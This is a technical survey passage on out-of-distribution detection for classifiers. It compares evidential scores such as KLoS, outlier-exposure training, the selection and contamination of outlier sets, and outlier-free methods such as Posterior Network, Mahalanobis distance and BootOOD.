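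This is partly intentional, since Corbière designed KLoS to detect classification errors and unfamiliar inputs together, and ambiguous images are often misclassified. Corbière and colleagues give the example of a photograph and a drawing of a husky, which a classifier confuses with a wolf. Both images have a maximum class probability of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.97. KLoS correctly ranks the drawing higher, at 104.71 against 97.85 for the photograph, but the small gap suggests that confusion between the classes accounts for most of both scores. Ambiguity in the labelled data can therefore make KLoS worse than precision when the only task is to detect unfamiliar inputs.

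### Is KLoS robust to the choice of outliers?

For an ideal network, KLoS has no advantage on unambiguous images. The reverse-KL outlier loss then leads to an output of the form (1 + e, 1, …, 1), where the evidence e is b times the share w determined by the density ratio. Differentiating KLoS with respect to e gives

−(b − e) · [ψ′(1 + e) − ψ′(K + e)]

where ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. The bracket is positive because ψ′ decreases, so KLoS falls steadily as e rises towards b. The share w can't exceed one, so an ideal network never assigns more than the target evidence. KLoS then ranks inputs in the same order as precision, mutual information and maximum class probability, and changing the outlier set affects them all equally.

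Any advantage must therefore come from ambiguous inputs or from ways that real networks depart from the ideal. One departure is excess evidence on unfamiliar inputs. Another is unusually even class probabilities despite normal precision, which KLoS and maximum class probability can detect but precision can't. This may matter after training on a poor outlier set. If a network learns nothing about unfamiliar photographs from house numbers, it may still classify those photographs less confidently, because its class probabilities come partly from the labelled data. Bitterwolf and colleagues made a similar argument for including classification confidence in a score.

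KLoS can detect an unfamiliar image even if its precision is not low, but only if the output differs from the prototype for the predicted class. If a network trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers gives a picture of a bus the parameters (101, 1, …, 1), with "truck" as the predicted class, KLoS is exactly zero and the bus is rated as familiar as any image can be. The same would be true with any other outlier set that led to this output.

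The experimental support comes from a comparison of three outlier sets, in which KLoS matched or beat mutual information and maximum class probability each time. This doesn't show that KLoS is stable, because a score can rank first with every outlier set and still vary by 14 points between them. The published chart gives no exact values for KLoS, so its range can't be calculated. The wording "outperforms or is on par with" also doesn't specify how often KLoS only equalled the other two scores.

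KLoS didn't always perform best without training outliers either. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on LSUN, its AUROC was 65.1%, compared with 65.6% for mutual information.

There doesn't seem to be an independent test of KLoS, though one may exist in less visible work. Such a test should repeat the swap and also vary τ, because KLoS depends on the absolute size of the α_k. Doubling every α_k leaves the ranking by precision unchanged but moves all the outputs relative to the prototype. If a developer mistakenly set τ to 1,001 for a network trained with a target of 101, an ordinary labelled image would score 56.9 and one with ten times too much evidence would score zero.

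The right τ is less obvious for networks trained without an evidential target. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts pretrained classifiers into evidential ones and reports that multiplying the logits by one number is often enough to make them usable as Dirichlet parameters. The resulting precision depends on that multiplier, so a prototype for such a network would have to be estimated from its outputs on labelled data.

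### A different target for the outliers

Instead of changing the score, one can change the output that the network is trained to give for outliers. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) argue in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* that the flat target is too close to the outputs that ambiguous labelled images receive. Networks also tend to give lower precision to images they misclassify. In the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the reverse-KL outlier loss, precision separated misclassified from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 88.7%, so low precision was far from specific to unfamiliar images.

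Their alternative is an output whose parameters are all well below one, such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This distribution concentrates in the corners of the simplex, so a probability vector drawn from it usually puts almost all its mass on one class, with each class equally likely to be the one. Mutual information is 0.84 for this output, compared with 0.10 for (3, 3, 3) and 0.03 for (10, 10, 10), so the gap to an ambiguous labelled image becomes much larger.

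Putting such a target into the reverse-KL loss would be the obvious way to train for it. Nandy and colleagues found that this could lead to uncontrolled parameter values. The difficulty must lie in the optimisation, because a KL divergence still has its minimum at the target. They therefore control the class probabilities and the precision separately, with the loss

L = E_in[−ln p_y(x) − s_in · S(x)] + λ · E_aux[−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x) − s_out · S(x)]

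Without the S terms, this is the outlier exposure loss. S(x) is the average of 1/(1 + exp(−z_k)) over the K logits, and λ is again the weight on the outliers. A positive s_in raises the logits of labelled images, and a negative s_out lowers those of outliers. S always lies between zero and one, so it can't overwhelm the rest of the loss, whereas α0 would. Nandy and colleagues suggest logits of roughly 5 for labelled images and −5 for outliers, which correspond to parameters of about 148 and 0.007.

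They tested the loss on VGG-16 networks, averaging three runs. The table gives AUROCs for mutual information, except in the last column, which gives AUROCs for differential entropy for the version with a negative s_out.

| Labelled data | Outliers | Test set | Reverse-KL | New loss, s_out > 0 | New loss, s_out < 0 | Differential entropy, s_out < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 97.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 6.0% |
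| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 83.8% | 92.2% | 94.5% | 38.1% |
| TinyImageNet | ImageNet sample | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 3.5% |

The version with a negative s_out is the best in all three rows, but in the last two, most of the improvement already appears with a positive s_out, which keeps the outlier outputs close to flat. Controlling precision separately from the class probabilities seems to have mattered more than making s_out negative. The result in the bottom row is less certain because some of the outliers may have belonged to known classes. Nandy and colleagues drew them at random from ImageNet, which is also the source of the TinyImageNet classes.

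In the last column, the score and the outlier target don't match. A sharp distribution has low differential entropy, which counts as certainty. The new target is extremely sharp, so outliers usually score as more familiar than labelled images. Reversing the score's sign would restore most of the lost performance for CIFAR-10 but give only 61.9% for CIFAR-100, because confident outputs on labelled images are also sharp.

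KLoS would not reverse in this way, because it measures outputs against the labelled target, which stays the same when the outlier target changes. With τ = 101, the closed form gives a score of about 1,009 for an output with all ten parameters at 0.1, four times the score of the flat output. However, the new loss sets no exact precision for labelled images, so τ would again have to be estimated. Nandy and colleagues' experiments also predate KLoS.

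A wider gap between outputs does not by itself make a score less dependent on the outlier set. For an input with density ratio r, the terms with S contribute −(s_in · r + λ · s_out) · S(x) to the loss, up to a positive factor. Adding the same number to every logit changes S but not the class probabilities. The loss therefore pushes all of this input's logits up if r is greater than λ · |s_out|/s_in and down if r is smaller. This effect weakens as S approaches zero or one. In the ideal case, precision therefore behaves almost like a switch between high and low, and its position still depends on the density ratio, which changes with the outlier set. The loss still does not constrain inputs that neither data source covers.

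Nandy and colleagues paired each labelled dataset with a single outlier set, so their experiments can't show whether some scores depend on the outlier set less than others. They do add a third AUROC for mutual information to the conflicting 92.6% from Corbière and colleagues and 74.0% from Shen and colleagues. With the same three datasets and the reverse-KL loss, Nandy and colleagues got 97.8%, although they used the same type of network as Corbière and colleagues. Details of training and image preparation can therefore change a score's AUROC by more than 20 points even when the outlier set is fixed, so a lead of a few points for KLoS in one implementation may not carry over to another.

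## What makes a good outlier set, and can training make up for a poor one?

Variety seems to matter most in an outlier set, provided the network can't separate the outliers from the labelled data by a superficial cue. The set should also contain no hidden examples of the known classes, which is harder to ensure when it is broad or close to the labelled data. Several training methods are designed to make better use of the outliers a developer has. Most published tests of these methods use broad collections, so they show little about whether training can make up for a poor one.

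### Diversity

In an early comparison from 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues trained ordinary softmax classifiers on CIFAR-10, with outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), averaged over several test sets. One in six test images was OOD, so a random score would have an AUPR of about 17%.

| Outliers | AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
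| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.1% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

The first and last rows come from their main experiment, whose settings may differ slightly. Going from ten classes to thirty added 6.6 points, but going from thirty to fifty added almost nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the outlier set matters, not just its size. The class experiment doesn't quite show this, because each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes also added images unless they held the total fixed.

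Another of their results is better evidence that variety matters. Cutting the Tiny Images outliers to 50,000 hardly affected detection. CIFAR-100, which is less varied, also has 50,000 training images, but its benefit levelled off about five points lower.

Two varied outlier sets can work about equally well even if their contents differ a lot. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia sentences with books from Project Gutenberg raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

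### How many outliers are enough?

The brief fine-tuning in the 2018 image experiments often used only about 800,000 pictures, 1% of the Tiny Images dataset. Since 50,000 pictures did nearly as well, a developer may not need a very large set if it is varied enough.

*AP-OOD* studies much smaller outlier sets, for language models that summarise or translate text. These models represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. Some earlier detectors averaged these vectors and measured how far the average lay from the training texts. Averaging can hide differences between texts, since tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same average as tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). AP-OOD instead learns several directions and, for each one, gives more weight to the tokens that match it. It then sums the squared differences between the text and the training corpus along these directions to get a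 squared distance d².

Without outliers, AP-OOD learns the directions from familiar texts alone. With N familiar texts and N′ outliers, it minimises

[Σ_in d² − λ · Σ_aux ln(1 − exp(−d²))] / (N + N′)

The first sum pulls familiar texts towards a distance of zero, and the second pushes outliers away. With λ = 1, an outlier at d² = 0.1 adds 2.35 to the bracket, while one at d² = 3 adds only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on outliers that still look familiar, and it leaves the language model frozen.

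The experiments varied the number of outliers from zero to 10,000. For a model that summarises BBC articles, adding more outlier text from the web collection C4 raised AUROC, and AP-OOD beat the other detectors at every number of outliers. AP-OOD had little room to improve, because without any outliers it already averaged an AUROC of 98.9% and an FPR95 of 4.7% over four test sets, compared with 91.6% and 27.8% for the best alternative. English-to-French translation was harder, with an average AUROC of 74.8% without outliers.

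The experiments used only one outlier collection per task, C4 for summaries and ParaCrawl for translation. They therefore show the value of more outliers from a suitable source, but not the effect of changing the source. *AP-OOD* describes the choice of outliers as crucial because they determine where the detector draws the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar texts.

### Closeness and realism

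Similarity to the labelled data helps partly because it removes easy cues. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a character-level language model on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, they converted the Wikipedia outliers to lower case and deleted characters that Penn Treebank lacks. Otherwise, a single capital letter could have identified an outlier. They report that making text outliers more like the in-distribution data in this way significantly improved detection.

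Closeness to the training data is not enough to make an outlier set good. Their CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved with CIFAR-10 as its outlier set, although both datasets contain small photographs of objects. Mukhoti and colleagues later gained about one to four points of AUROC from the same pairing. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a lack of variety may have limited its value. Closeness and variety are also hard to separate in the evidential experiment, where CIFAR-100 helped far more than LSUN or SVHN.

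The outliers don't have to resemble the test data. Using photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers raised a handwritten-digit classifier's AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%, although the photographs look nothing like digits.

In 2018 realism seemed important too. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method that trains a generative adversarial network to produce outliers near the classifier's decision boundary. Training with these images raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training of the same classifier with real photographs raised it to 97.2%. The classifier had by then seen both kinds of outliers, which slightly favours the photographs, but the gap is large. Later results weaken the case against synthetic images, although noise remains a poor choice. Mukhoti and colleagues' generated images beat two real collections, and *RODEO*'s did at least as well as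 ImageNet on most of the paper's datasets.

### Hidden examples of the known classes

A broad collection of photographs will probably include cats and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes. A collection close to the known classes has the same problem, and it often isn't clear where a known class ends. For instance, CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has a truck class.

The formula for the ideal precision shows when such contamination matters. Suppose a share ε of the outlier set comes from the in-distribution data, and r is an input's density ratio for the clean part of the set. The ratio for the whole set is then

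1/(ε + (1 − ε)/r)

This rises with r, so the ideal ranking by precision stays the same. With ten classes, b = 100, λ = 1 and ε = 10%, the precision of a clearly familiar image falls only from 110 to 101.

Uneven contamination is worse. Suppose the contaminating 10% is all automobiles, which also make up 10% of CIFAR-10. Automobiles are then equally common in both sources, so their ideal precision is 60, while cats and ships keep 110. Any foreign image with a precision between 60 and 110 would look more familiar than an automobile.

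Even uniform contamination may harm real networks. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that a network trained on unfiltered outliers overfits them and learns low-level differences between the two collections instead of differences in content. On its CIFAR-10 benchmark, where TinyImageNet supplies the unlabelled images, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 50.5%, compared with 46.0% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone. This suggests that contaminated outliers did harm, but the figures come from different experiments and the training may have differed.

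The paper's own method, PSA, sorts the unlabelled images during training. After thirty passes through the labelled data, it records the energy scores of the labelled images. If an unlabelled image looks more familiar than 90% of the labelled ones, PSA adds it to the labelled data under its predicted class. It treats images that look less familiar than 70% of the labelled ones as outliers and leaves out the rest. PSA repeats the sorting on every pass and finally trains again on the last selection.

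FPR95 fell to 13.1%. It was 20.5% without the middle group, when every image had to be treated as either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Poorly chosen thresholds can make the method far worse than using no outliers. FPR95 rose to 87.4% with a much looser rule for adding images to the labelled data and a much stricter one for outliers. One of the six test sets comes from TinyImageNet, as do the training outliers, so the averages probably overstate how well the method works.

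### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

For years, 80 Million Tiny Images was the standard outlier set for CIFAR classifiers. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman assembled it by searching the web for tens of thousands of English nouns. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of the same collection, so the outliers had the same resolution and processing as the CIFAR images. A network therefore had few superficial cues to tell the outliers from CIFAR images, which may be one reason the collection worked so well.

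Torralba, Fergus and Freeman withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images in June 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs, with offensive images filed under them. The three researchers considered the dataset too large, and its images too small, for anyone to check reliably by eye.

No single collection has taken its place. Hendrycks released about 300,000 of its images as a substitute, after filtering out CIFAR classes and offensive material. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, the OpenOOD benchmark uses 597 ImageNet classes, and other recent work uses TinyImageNet. Some researchers kept using the original, including Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), who trained on it three years after the withdrawal in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Results for a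 new method tested with TinyImageNet are therefore hard to compare with published results that used the original.

### Training on the hardest outliers

A network soon learns to recognise most outliers, which then contribute little to training. Selection methods therefore score a pool of outliers with the current network, train on those that score most like in-distribution data, and repeat with the updated network.

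Hendrycks and colleagues tried a version of outlier exposure that gives difficult outliers more weight. The network became better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise. They conclude that training on outliers close to the known classes isn't enough for a network to recognise other kinds. Later selection methods did better on average. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues with a CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 43.1%, while two selection methods, ATOM and POEM, had 37.8% and 34.8%.

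Selecting hard outliers makes contamination worse. Suppose 2% of 100,000 candidates show known classes, and training keeps the 10,000 that the network scores as most familiar. If all 2,000 of those images are kept, they make up 20% of the training outliers. PSA instead adds such images to the labelled data. But a pickup truck that a CIFAR-10 network scores as familiar could be a valuable near miss or a member of the truck class, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Skipping the most familiar few per cent of the pool guards against contamination, but it also discards some of the most useful outliers.

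### Mixing outliers with labelled images

Mixture outlier exposure, or MixOE, creates training examples between the two sources. It blends a labelled image and an outlier pixel by pixel and blends their targets in the same proportion:

x̃ = t · x_in + (1 − t) · x_out

ỹ = t · y + (1 − t) · u

Here y puts all probability on the correct class, u is the uniform distribution, and t is a random number between zero and one. With ten classes and t = 0.7, the target is 73% for the correct class and 3% for each of the others. The network should therefore lose confidence gradually as an image becomes more foreign.

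*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) blends the network's logits instead of the pixels. The method feeds both images through the network separately, takes the weighted average of their logits, and compares the resulting probabilities with ỹ. It also adds a consistency term, the distance between this average and the logits for the blended image, to penalise abrupt changes in the output between a labelled image and an outlier.

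They trained on photographs of birds, aircraft and butterflies and held out some classes of each for testing. For training outliers, they used WebVision, a collection of 2.4 million web images, after removing images of the three subjects. The table gives FPR95 with t spread evenly between zero and one.

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| MixOE with consistency | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
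| Logit mixture | 12.8% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Logit mixture with consistency | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Blending logits alone did worse than MixOE on all three datasets, so the improvement comes from the consistency term. But this term also lowered MixOE's classification accuracy on birds from 84.9% to 79.6%. The table doesn't include ordinary outlier exposure, and most of the error rates are so low that small differences mean little.

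Mixing could be applied to evidential training. If the loss for a blended image is t times the KL divergence to the labelled target plus 1 − t times the divergence to the flat one, the best output has the parameter 1 + t·b for the correct class and 1 for the others. With b = 100 and t = 0.7, that is (71, 1, …, 1), with a precision of 80. Blended images would then have explicit precision targets between those for labelled images and outliers. Shinohara and colleagues did not train or test an evidential classifier, but they observed that the consistency term pushed the logits of outliers towards zero. In an evidential network, logits of zero give exactly the flat output.

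### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Wang and colleagues start from the difference between the training outliers and the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. They measure it by the Wasserstein distance, which treats two distributions as piles of earth and asks how far, on average, one must move the earth to turn one pile into the other. Their method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), trains on the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the outlier set:

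min_θ { R_in(θ) + λ · max_Q E_Q[ℓ(θ; x)] }, with W(Q, P_aux) ≤ ρ

Here θ stands for the network's weights, R_in for the usual loss on labelled data, and P_aux for the distribution of training outliers. As in ordinary outlier exposure, the loss ℓ is high when the network is confident. The maximum is over every distribution Q within the distance ρ.

Their theory explains what this might achieve. Let L be the fastest rate at which ℓ can change with distance, and P_test the distribution of unfamiliar inputs in deployment. For ordinary outlier exposure, the mismatch adds at most λ · L · W(P_test, P_aux) to the expected loss. With DAL, this term shrinks to

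λ · L · max{W(P_test, P_aux) − ρ, 0}

This reduction can be offset, because the worst distribution within distance ρ can have a loss up to L·ρ higher than the outlier set's. If the deployed inputs lie further away than ρ, the increase could cancel the whole reduction. DAL's guarantee is better only to the extent that the network can keep the loss low for all distributions within ρ. The bound is an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't imply poor detection.

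No computer can search all nearby distributions directly. A standard mathematical result turns the problem into a search around each outlier, with a price γ for every unit of distance. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of outliers and compute their features, the numbers that the network passes to its final layer.
2. Add a small random change p to each outlier's features, and adjust it in ten steps to increase ℓ − γ · ‖p‖₁, where ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes.
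3. Raise γ if the average change is larger than ρ, and lower it if the change is smaller.
4. Train the network on labelled images and the altered outliers.

The search moves an outlier's features to a region where the network is too confident, often towards a known class. This resembles hard-outlier selection but can create examples that the outlier set doesn't contain.

With 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, DAL reduced the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 43.1% to 29.7%. FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers but only from 16.3% to 16.1% on LSUN. For CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure already worked well, average FPR95 fell from 4.7% to 2.7% and AUROC rose by 0.1 points.

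The radius ρ is hard to choose. If it is too small, it won't reach the inputs seen in deployment, and if it is too large, training can fail, as it did when Wang and colleagues combined a large radius with large search steps. They tuned ρ on data held out from the labelled images and the outliers, but such data can't show how far away the inputs in deployment will be.

### Changing the detector

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* keeps the outliers as they are and changes what the network learns from them. Its method, RecOE, learns two small sets of directions in the network's feature space, one for labelled images and one for outliers. For each set, it reconstructs an image's features from those directions alone and measures the error. The score is the outlier error minus the labelled error, so a high value means the image resembles the labelled images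 more than the outliers. Training reduces each group's error with its own directions, penalises a small error with the other group's directions, and discourages overlap between the two sets.

RecOE lowered FPR95 from outlier exposure's 13.8% to 4.4% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with TinyImageNet as the outliers. For a classifier of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K, it lowered FPR95 from 61.9% to 36.3% and raised AUROC from 81.6% to 91.1%.

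Most of RecOE's ImageNet performance seems to come from the directions for labelled images. A version with only these directions had an FPR95 of 38.2%, while one with only the outlier directions had 76.6%. RecOE might therefore depend less on the outliers than its design suggests, although the version without outlier directions may still have used outliers to train the network.

With 100 ImageNet classes as labelled data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had a better FPR95 than outlier exposure (63.57% against 69.17%) but a worse AUROC (80.78% against 85.78%). It also raised classification accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9%.

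RecOE rejected more OOD images than ordinary outlier exposure at the FPR95 threshold, but the ones it accepted had lower uncertainty relative to the in-distribution images. The published figures imply that, on average, an accepted OOD image was more uncertain than 70–73% of in-distribution images with RecOE, compared with 79–82% with outlier exposure. A developer who can tolerate more false alarms and sets a stricter threshold might therefore do better with ordinary outlier exposure.

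The paper takes this result as a sign that RecOE doesn't rely solely on a diverse outlier set, but only the FPR95 supports that. RecOE's AUROC was 9.5 points higher than outlier exposure's with ImageNet-21K and 5.0 points lower with the 800 classes, although the labelled data had also changed.

### Do these methods rescue a poor outlier set?

To test whether training can make up for a poor outlier set, one would train each method on the same labelled data twice, once with a good outlier set and once with a poor one. The experiments described above rarely do this.

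| Method | Training outliers | Different outlier sets for the same labelled data? |
|---|---|---|
| POEM | Two broad image collections | Yes, one swap |
| PSA | TinyImageNet | No |
| MixOE and logit mixture, in Shinohara and colleagues | WebVision | No |
| DAL, main experiments | 80 Million Tiny Images | No |
| *AP-OOD* | C4 or ParaCrawl | No, only different amounts |
| RecOE | TinyImageNet, ImageNet-21K or 800 ImageNet classes | No, the labelled data changed too |

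All of them use several test sets, but none starts from outliers as narrow as house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Not every method would probably help in that case. Selection can only choose among house numbers. Mixing would produce photographs with faint digits, and a network could meet the blended targets by estimating how much of a house number each picture contains, without learning anything about unfamiliar photographs. DAL has a better chance because its search can change the features that mark an outlier as a house number. But if it removes them completely, the result may look like an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph, and the network would then be trained to give both a confident and an uncertain output for nearly the same features.

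Comparing Wang and colleagues' results with those in the RecOE paper comes close to swapping only the outlier set. Both studies used the same type of network, trained on CIFAR-10, and largely the same test sets, but different outliers. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Method | 80 Million Tiny Images | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum class probability | 50.2% | 52.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 13.8% |
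| Energy training | 3.5% | 18.2% |
| POEM | 2.8% | 17.8% |

The results without outliers are similar, which makes the comparison more credible. POEM and energy training both beat outlier exposure with Tiny Images but do worse than it with TinyImageNet. So a remedy that improves on ordinary outlier exposure with one outlier set may lose its advantage with another. However, the studies also differ in their training settings, and one or both methods may have needed retuning for the new outliers.

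None of these experiments used an evidential classifier. Energy training comes closest, because the energy score ranks inputs exactly as precision does. Its AUROC fell eight points, from 98.9% with Tiny Images to 90.9% with TinyImageNet, while that of outlier exposure fell only 1.4 points, from 98.9% to 97.5%. This is consistent with the idea that scores based on precision depend more on the outlier set than maximum class probability does, but two separately run studies can't establish it.

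## Can outliers be left out of training altogether?

A developer who doubts every available outlier set can train without one, so that detection no longer depends on the choice of outliers. Detection is then worse than with a well-chosen set but better than with a poor one. However, the methods that train without outliers have their own settings, and some of these affect detection as much as changing the outlier set did.

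### Evidence from a density model

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that no collection of outliers can represent everything outside the labelled data, and that a network trained on one can still give any precision at all to inputs unlike it. Their classifier computes its evidence from a density, so that evidence has to run out away from the training data:

1. An encoder network turns the image into a short list of numbers z, six by default, which is its position in a latent space.
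2. For each class c, a normalising flow gives the density p(z|c) of that class at this position. A flow bends a simple bell-shaped distribution with invertible functions, so its density has an exact formula and always integrates to one.
3. The classifier multiplies this density by N_c, the number of training images in the class. The product is a pseudo-count, β_c = N_c · p(z|c).
4. It adds one to each pseudo-count to get the Dirichlet parameters, α_c = 1 + β_c.

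The precision is therefore α0 = K + Σ_c N_c · p(z|c). Suppose a class has 5,000 training images that follow a standard normal distribution in two latent dimensions, far from the other nine classes. The density at the centre is 0.159, which gives 796 units of evidence and a precision of 806. At three standard deviations from the centre the precision is 19, and at five it is 10.0, the precision of the flat output.

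The total evidence over the latent space always equals the number of training images, so high evidence near the data leaves little for other regions. An ordinary evidential network does not fix this total. The training loss is the evidential loss without outliers, with the weight w set to 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a target of 100,000 units of evidence.

However, the budget applies to positions in the latent space, not to images. The encoder can still map a house number to the same region as trucks without violating any constraint in the loss, and the house number would then get as much evidence as a truck. The pseudo-counts also depend on the scale of the latent space. If the encoder halved all distances in a six-dimensional space, every density would rise 64-fold without any new data. Charpentier and colleagues add batch normalisation after the encoder to stabilise training, which also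 limits such rescaling.

The density model is important. On Sensorless Drive, a dataset of electric-motor measurements, Charpentier and colleagues held out two of the eleven fault classes as OOD data. The AUPR for precision was 88.7% with the flows and 31.2% without them.

### Posterior Network against classifiers trained on outliers

Charpentier and colleagues compared their method with evidential classifiers trained on outliers. For MNIST digits, they tested on K-MNIST (Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They also tested on unscaled images, which had pixel values up to 255, while the training images had values up to 1. The table gives AUPR with familiar images as the positive class, so the values are not comparable with AUROCs. A random score would get an AUPR of about 17%.

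| Model | Training outliers | K-MNIST | FashionMNIST | Unscaled K-MNIST | Unscaled FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL | Uniform noise | 53.8% | 72.2% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| Reverse-KL | FashionMNIST | 78.1% | 100.0% | 9.1% | 87.5% |
| Older KL loss | Uniform noise | 93.4% | 98.2% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Posterior Network | None | 94.6% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Ten ordinary networks | None | 96.5% | 96.8% | 42.3% | 37.7% |

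The two reverse-KL rows also form a small experiment in swapping outliers, published a year before Corbière and colleagues' experiment. Replacing noise with clothing raised AUPR on Japanese characters by 24 points. It did not help with unscaled characters, where an AUPR of 9% is close to the lowest possible value, so the network rated nearly all of them as more familiar than the digits.

The reverse-KL rows make Posterior Network's advantage on ordinary images look more convincing than it is. The older loss, with the same noise, did almost as well as Posterior Network, so the reverse-KL network may have trained badly. An ensemble of ordinary networks did slightly better than Posterior Network on K-MNIST. Posterior Network was far ahead of everything else only on the unscaled images.

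A second comparison uses VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. The last two columns again give AUPR. The ensemble has no precision, so its last column uses the variance of the predictions.

| Model | Training outliers | Classification accuracy | Maximum class probability | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL | Uniform noise | 60.1% | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Reverse-KL | CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 56.7% | 73.4% |
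| Posterior Network | None | 90.1% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble | None | 91.3% | 80.1% | 75.1% |

With CIFAR-100 as the outlier set, precision is within 2.2 points of Posterior Network's, a gap smaller than the standard error of 2.3. Most of Posterior Network's lead over the noise-trained classifier is therefore due to the choice of noise as the outlier set. The noise-trained classifier also got only 60% of CIFAR-10 images right, which is very poor for VGG-16 and another sign that training failed.

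### KLoSNet and Mahalanobis distance

A developer can also keep an ordinary evidential classifier and refine the score. KLoS misses confident mistakes because it uses only the predicted class's target. If the classifier gives a cat exactly the output intended for a dog, the distance to the cat target is about 519, twice the distance for a flat output.

KLoSNet tries to estimate this distance. Corbière had earlier used squared error to train an auxiliary network to predict the probability that a fixed, ordinary classifier gives to the correct class. KLoSNet uses the same approach to predict the distance from the correct class's target. During training, that distance is computed using the labels. On a new image, the auxiliary network predicts it.

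This distance differs from KLoS only for misclassified images, which are rare in the training data of an accurate classifier. Corbière suggests that future work could generate more such errors. An unfamiliar image has no correct class, so KLoSNet has to extrapolate, just as the classifier does.

Mahalanobis distance, an older baseline, doesn't need an evidential classifier. It fits one bell-shaped cloud per class to the network's features h and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cloud:

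min_c (h − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m_c)

Here m_c is the average feature vector of class c, and S is the covariance matrix shared by all classes. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. If the variance is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, moving two units from the centre gives a squared distance of 1 along the first axis and 16 along the second.

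The table compares these scores with mutual information after outlier training. All results are AUROCs for VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and TinyImageNet as the test set.

| Score | Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | None | 80.6% |
| KLoS | None | 85.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 86.4% |
| KLoSNet | None | 86.6% |
| Mutual information | SVHN | 78.5% |
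| Mutual information | LSUN | 82.9% |
| Mutual information | CIFAR-100 | 92.6% |

KLoSNet's lead of 0.2 points over Mahalanobis distance is too small to be meaningful. Both beat mutual information with LSUN or SVHN as the training outliers, but score about six points below it with CIFAR-100. Training without outliers therefore avoids the harm of a poor outlier set but loses the benefit of a good one.

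Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the developer is to find a good outlier set. With LSUN and SVHN as the outlier sets, the average is 80.7%, so outlier training with mutual information beats KLoSNet on average only if the developer would pick a set as good as CIFAR-100 about half the time or more. The doubts about the 92.6% also apply to this calculation. With the same three datasets, Nandy and colleagues got 97.8% and Shen and colleagues 74.0%, so leaving outliers out could lose as much as 11 points or gain as much as 13.

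Mahalanobis distance is also less dependable on other data. On the near-OOD test sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, its AUROC was 86.7% for a CIFAR-10 classifier but 59.2% for CIFAR-100 and 61.9% for ImageNet-200 (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025, *BootOOD*). Maximum class probability reached 83.3% on ImageNet-200 with no extra work.

### Outliers made from the classifier's own features

BootOOD still trains on outliers but makes them from the labelled data. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class gather tightly around their average. The class averages all lie at about the same distance m from a common centre, with the same angle between any two of them.

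After this first phase, BootOOD takes the features of two images from different classes and mixes them:

h_mix = t · h_i + (1 − t) · h_j

where t is a random number between zero and one. Under neural collapse, the squared distance of such a mixture from the centre is

m² · [1 − 2t(1 − t) · K/(K − 1)]

With ten classes, a half-and-half mixture lies at two thirds of the usual distance from the centre, so these pseudo-outliers fall between the classes and closer to the centre. An auxiliary part of the network assigns them to four shells inside the usual radius, and a further penalty discourages them from pointing towards any class. At test time, BootOOD discards the auxiliary part and applies an ordinary score to the classifier.

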